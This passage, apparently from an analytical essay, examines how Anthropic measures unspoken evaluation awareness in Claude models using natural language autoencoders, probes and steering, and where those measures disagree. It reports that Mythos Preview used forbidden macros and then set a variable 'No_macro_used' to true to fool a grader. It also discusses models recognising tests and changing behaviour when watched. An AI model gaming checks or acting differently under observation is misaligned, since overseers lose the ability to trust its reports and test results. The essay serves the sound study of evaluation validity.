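The researchers first discarded audits that openly mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They then used the verbaliser from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to describe the activation just before each of the model's turns. They found no awareness in 83.0% of turns, and 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, which the model mostly did not mention. As a control, they examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' ordinary coding sessions. Only seven (roughly 0.3%) showed latent awareness, and the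 model did not mention it in any of them.

The difference is large, but the sessions also differed in subject. The audits that produced the most unspoken awareness involved threats of shutdown, high-stakes decisions with little supervision, or the discovery of something unethical, all rare in everyday programming. Anthropic acknowledges that false readings could be more common in real situations with higher stakes. In one audit, a simulated credit-union customer hinted at suicidal thoughts, and the model gently offered crisis resources. In its written reasoning, the model treated the customer as a person in distress, while the NLA's text called the exchange a safety test. To interpret this, we would need to know what the NLA produces when a real customer writes the same thing.

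Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, published on 7 May 2026, made a broader comparison. NLA texts indicated evaluation awareness in 16% of cases in a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, although Claude never mentioned being evaluated. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1% in real claude.ai conversations with users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

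The low rate in real conversations shows that the NLA does not produce talk of testing for every input, but the 26% could still be wrong because benchmark problems also differ from ordinary chats in format and subject. The verbaliser may also recognise a benchmark problem when the model being studied has not. Comparing SWE-bench with similar coding requests from real users would remove some of the differences in format and subject. The coding sessions used as a control for Mythos Preview come closer to this comparison, but Anthropic did not match them to particular test problems.

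Frequent awareness of evaluations also need not have a large effect on behaviour. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in Mythos Preview's alignment scores on the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness. When it steered an early version of the model, cooperation with misuse rose most. Deception scores rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and misaligned behaviour remained less common than in the unsteered Opus 4.6. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use. Anthropic has so far seen only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

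Models may also adapt their work to a grader, whether or not they suspect a safety test. During training, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to complete a task without using macros. The model used them anyway, then defined an unused variable, "No_macro_used", and set it to true. The NLA's texts suggested that the model was thinking about being graded, though it had not written this. Anthropic did not test whether these thoughts caused the behaviour.

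Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 measures this "grader awareness" separately. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks, which is some evidence that this awareness affects what the model writes.

### Measures that disagree

Researchers can't check estimates of unspoken awareness against a known answer, so they compare methods with one another. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also built a probe from prompts that described a situation as a test and prompts that didn't. The probe was noisy and correlated weakly with the NLA's texts. Anthropic was more confident in cases that both methods flagged, which is a reasonable way to choose examples. But when two measures of the same thing disagree this much, at least one must be poor, and the estimated overall rate of awareness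 depends heavily on which measure a developer reports.

Even counts of how often models write that they are being evaluated can conflict. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card, notes that Anthropic found more verbalised awareness in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, while results from the automated auditor Petri suggested the opposite. Anthropic believes the Petri result is wrong.

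Another review, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that its evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the earlier experiments, since Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge the oracle's descriptions of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's NLAs consist of copies of the model they describe. The review argues that some conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but it does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

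According to the cards, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute tested what these Claude models do and write. Such tests can show that a model often mentions testing, or recognises a test when asked, but not whether unspoken awareness changes its behaviour. An outside evaluator with access to the activations could repeat the subtraction with their own prompts and have people or another company's model judge the answers. They could also apply the same directions while the model handles real requests. Any loss of caution there could not be due to the model no longer recognising a test, because it would not be in one.
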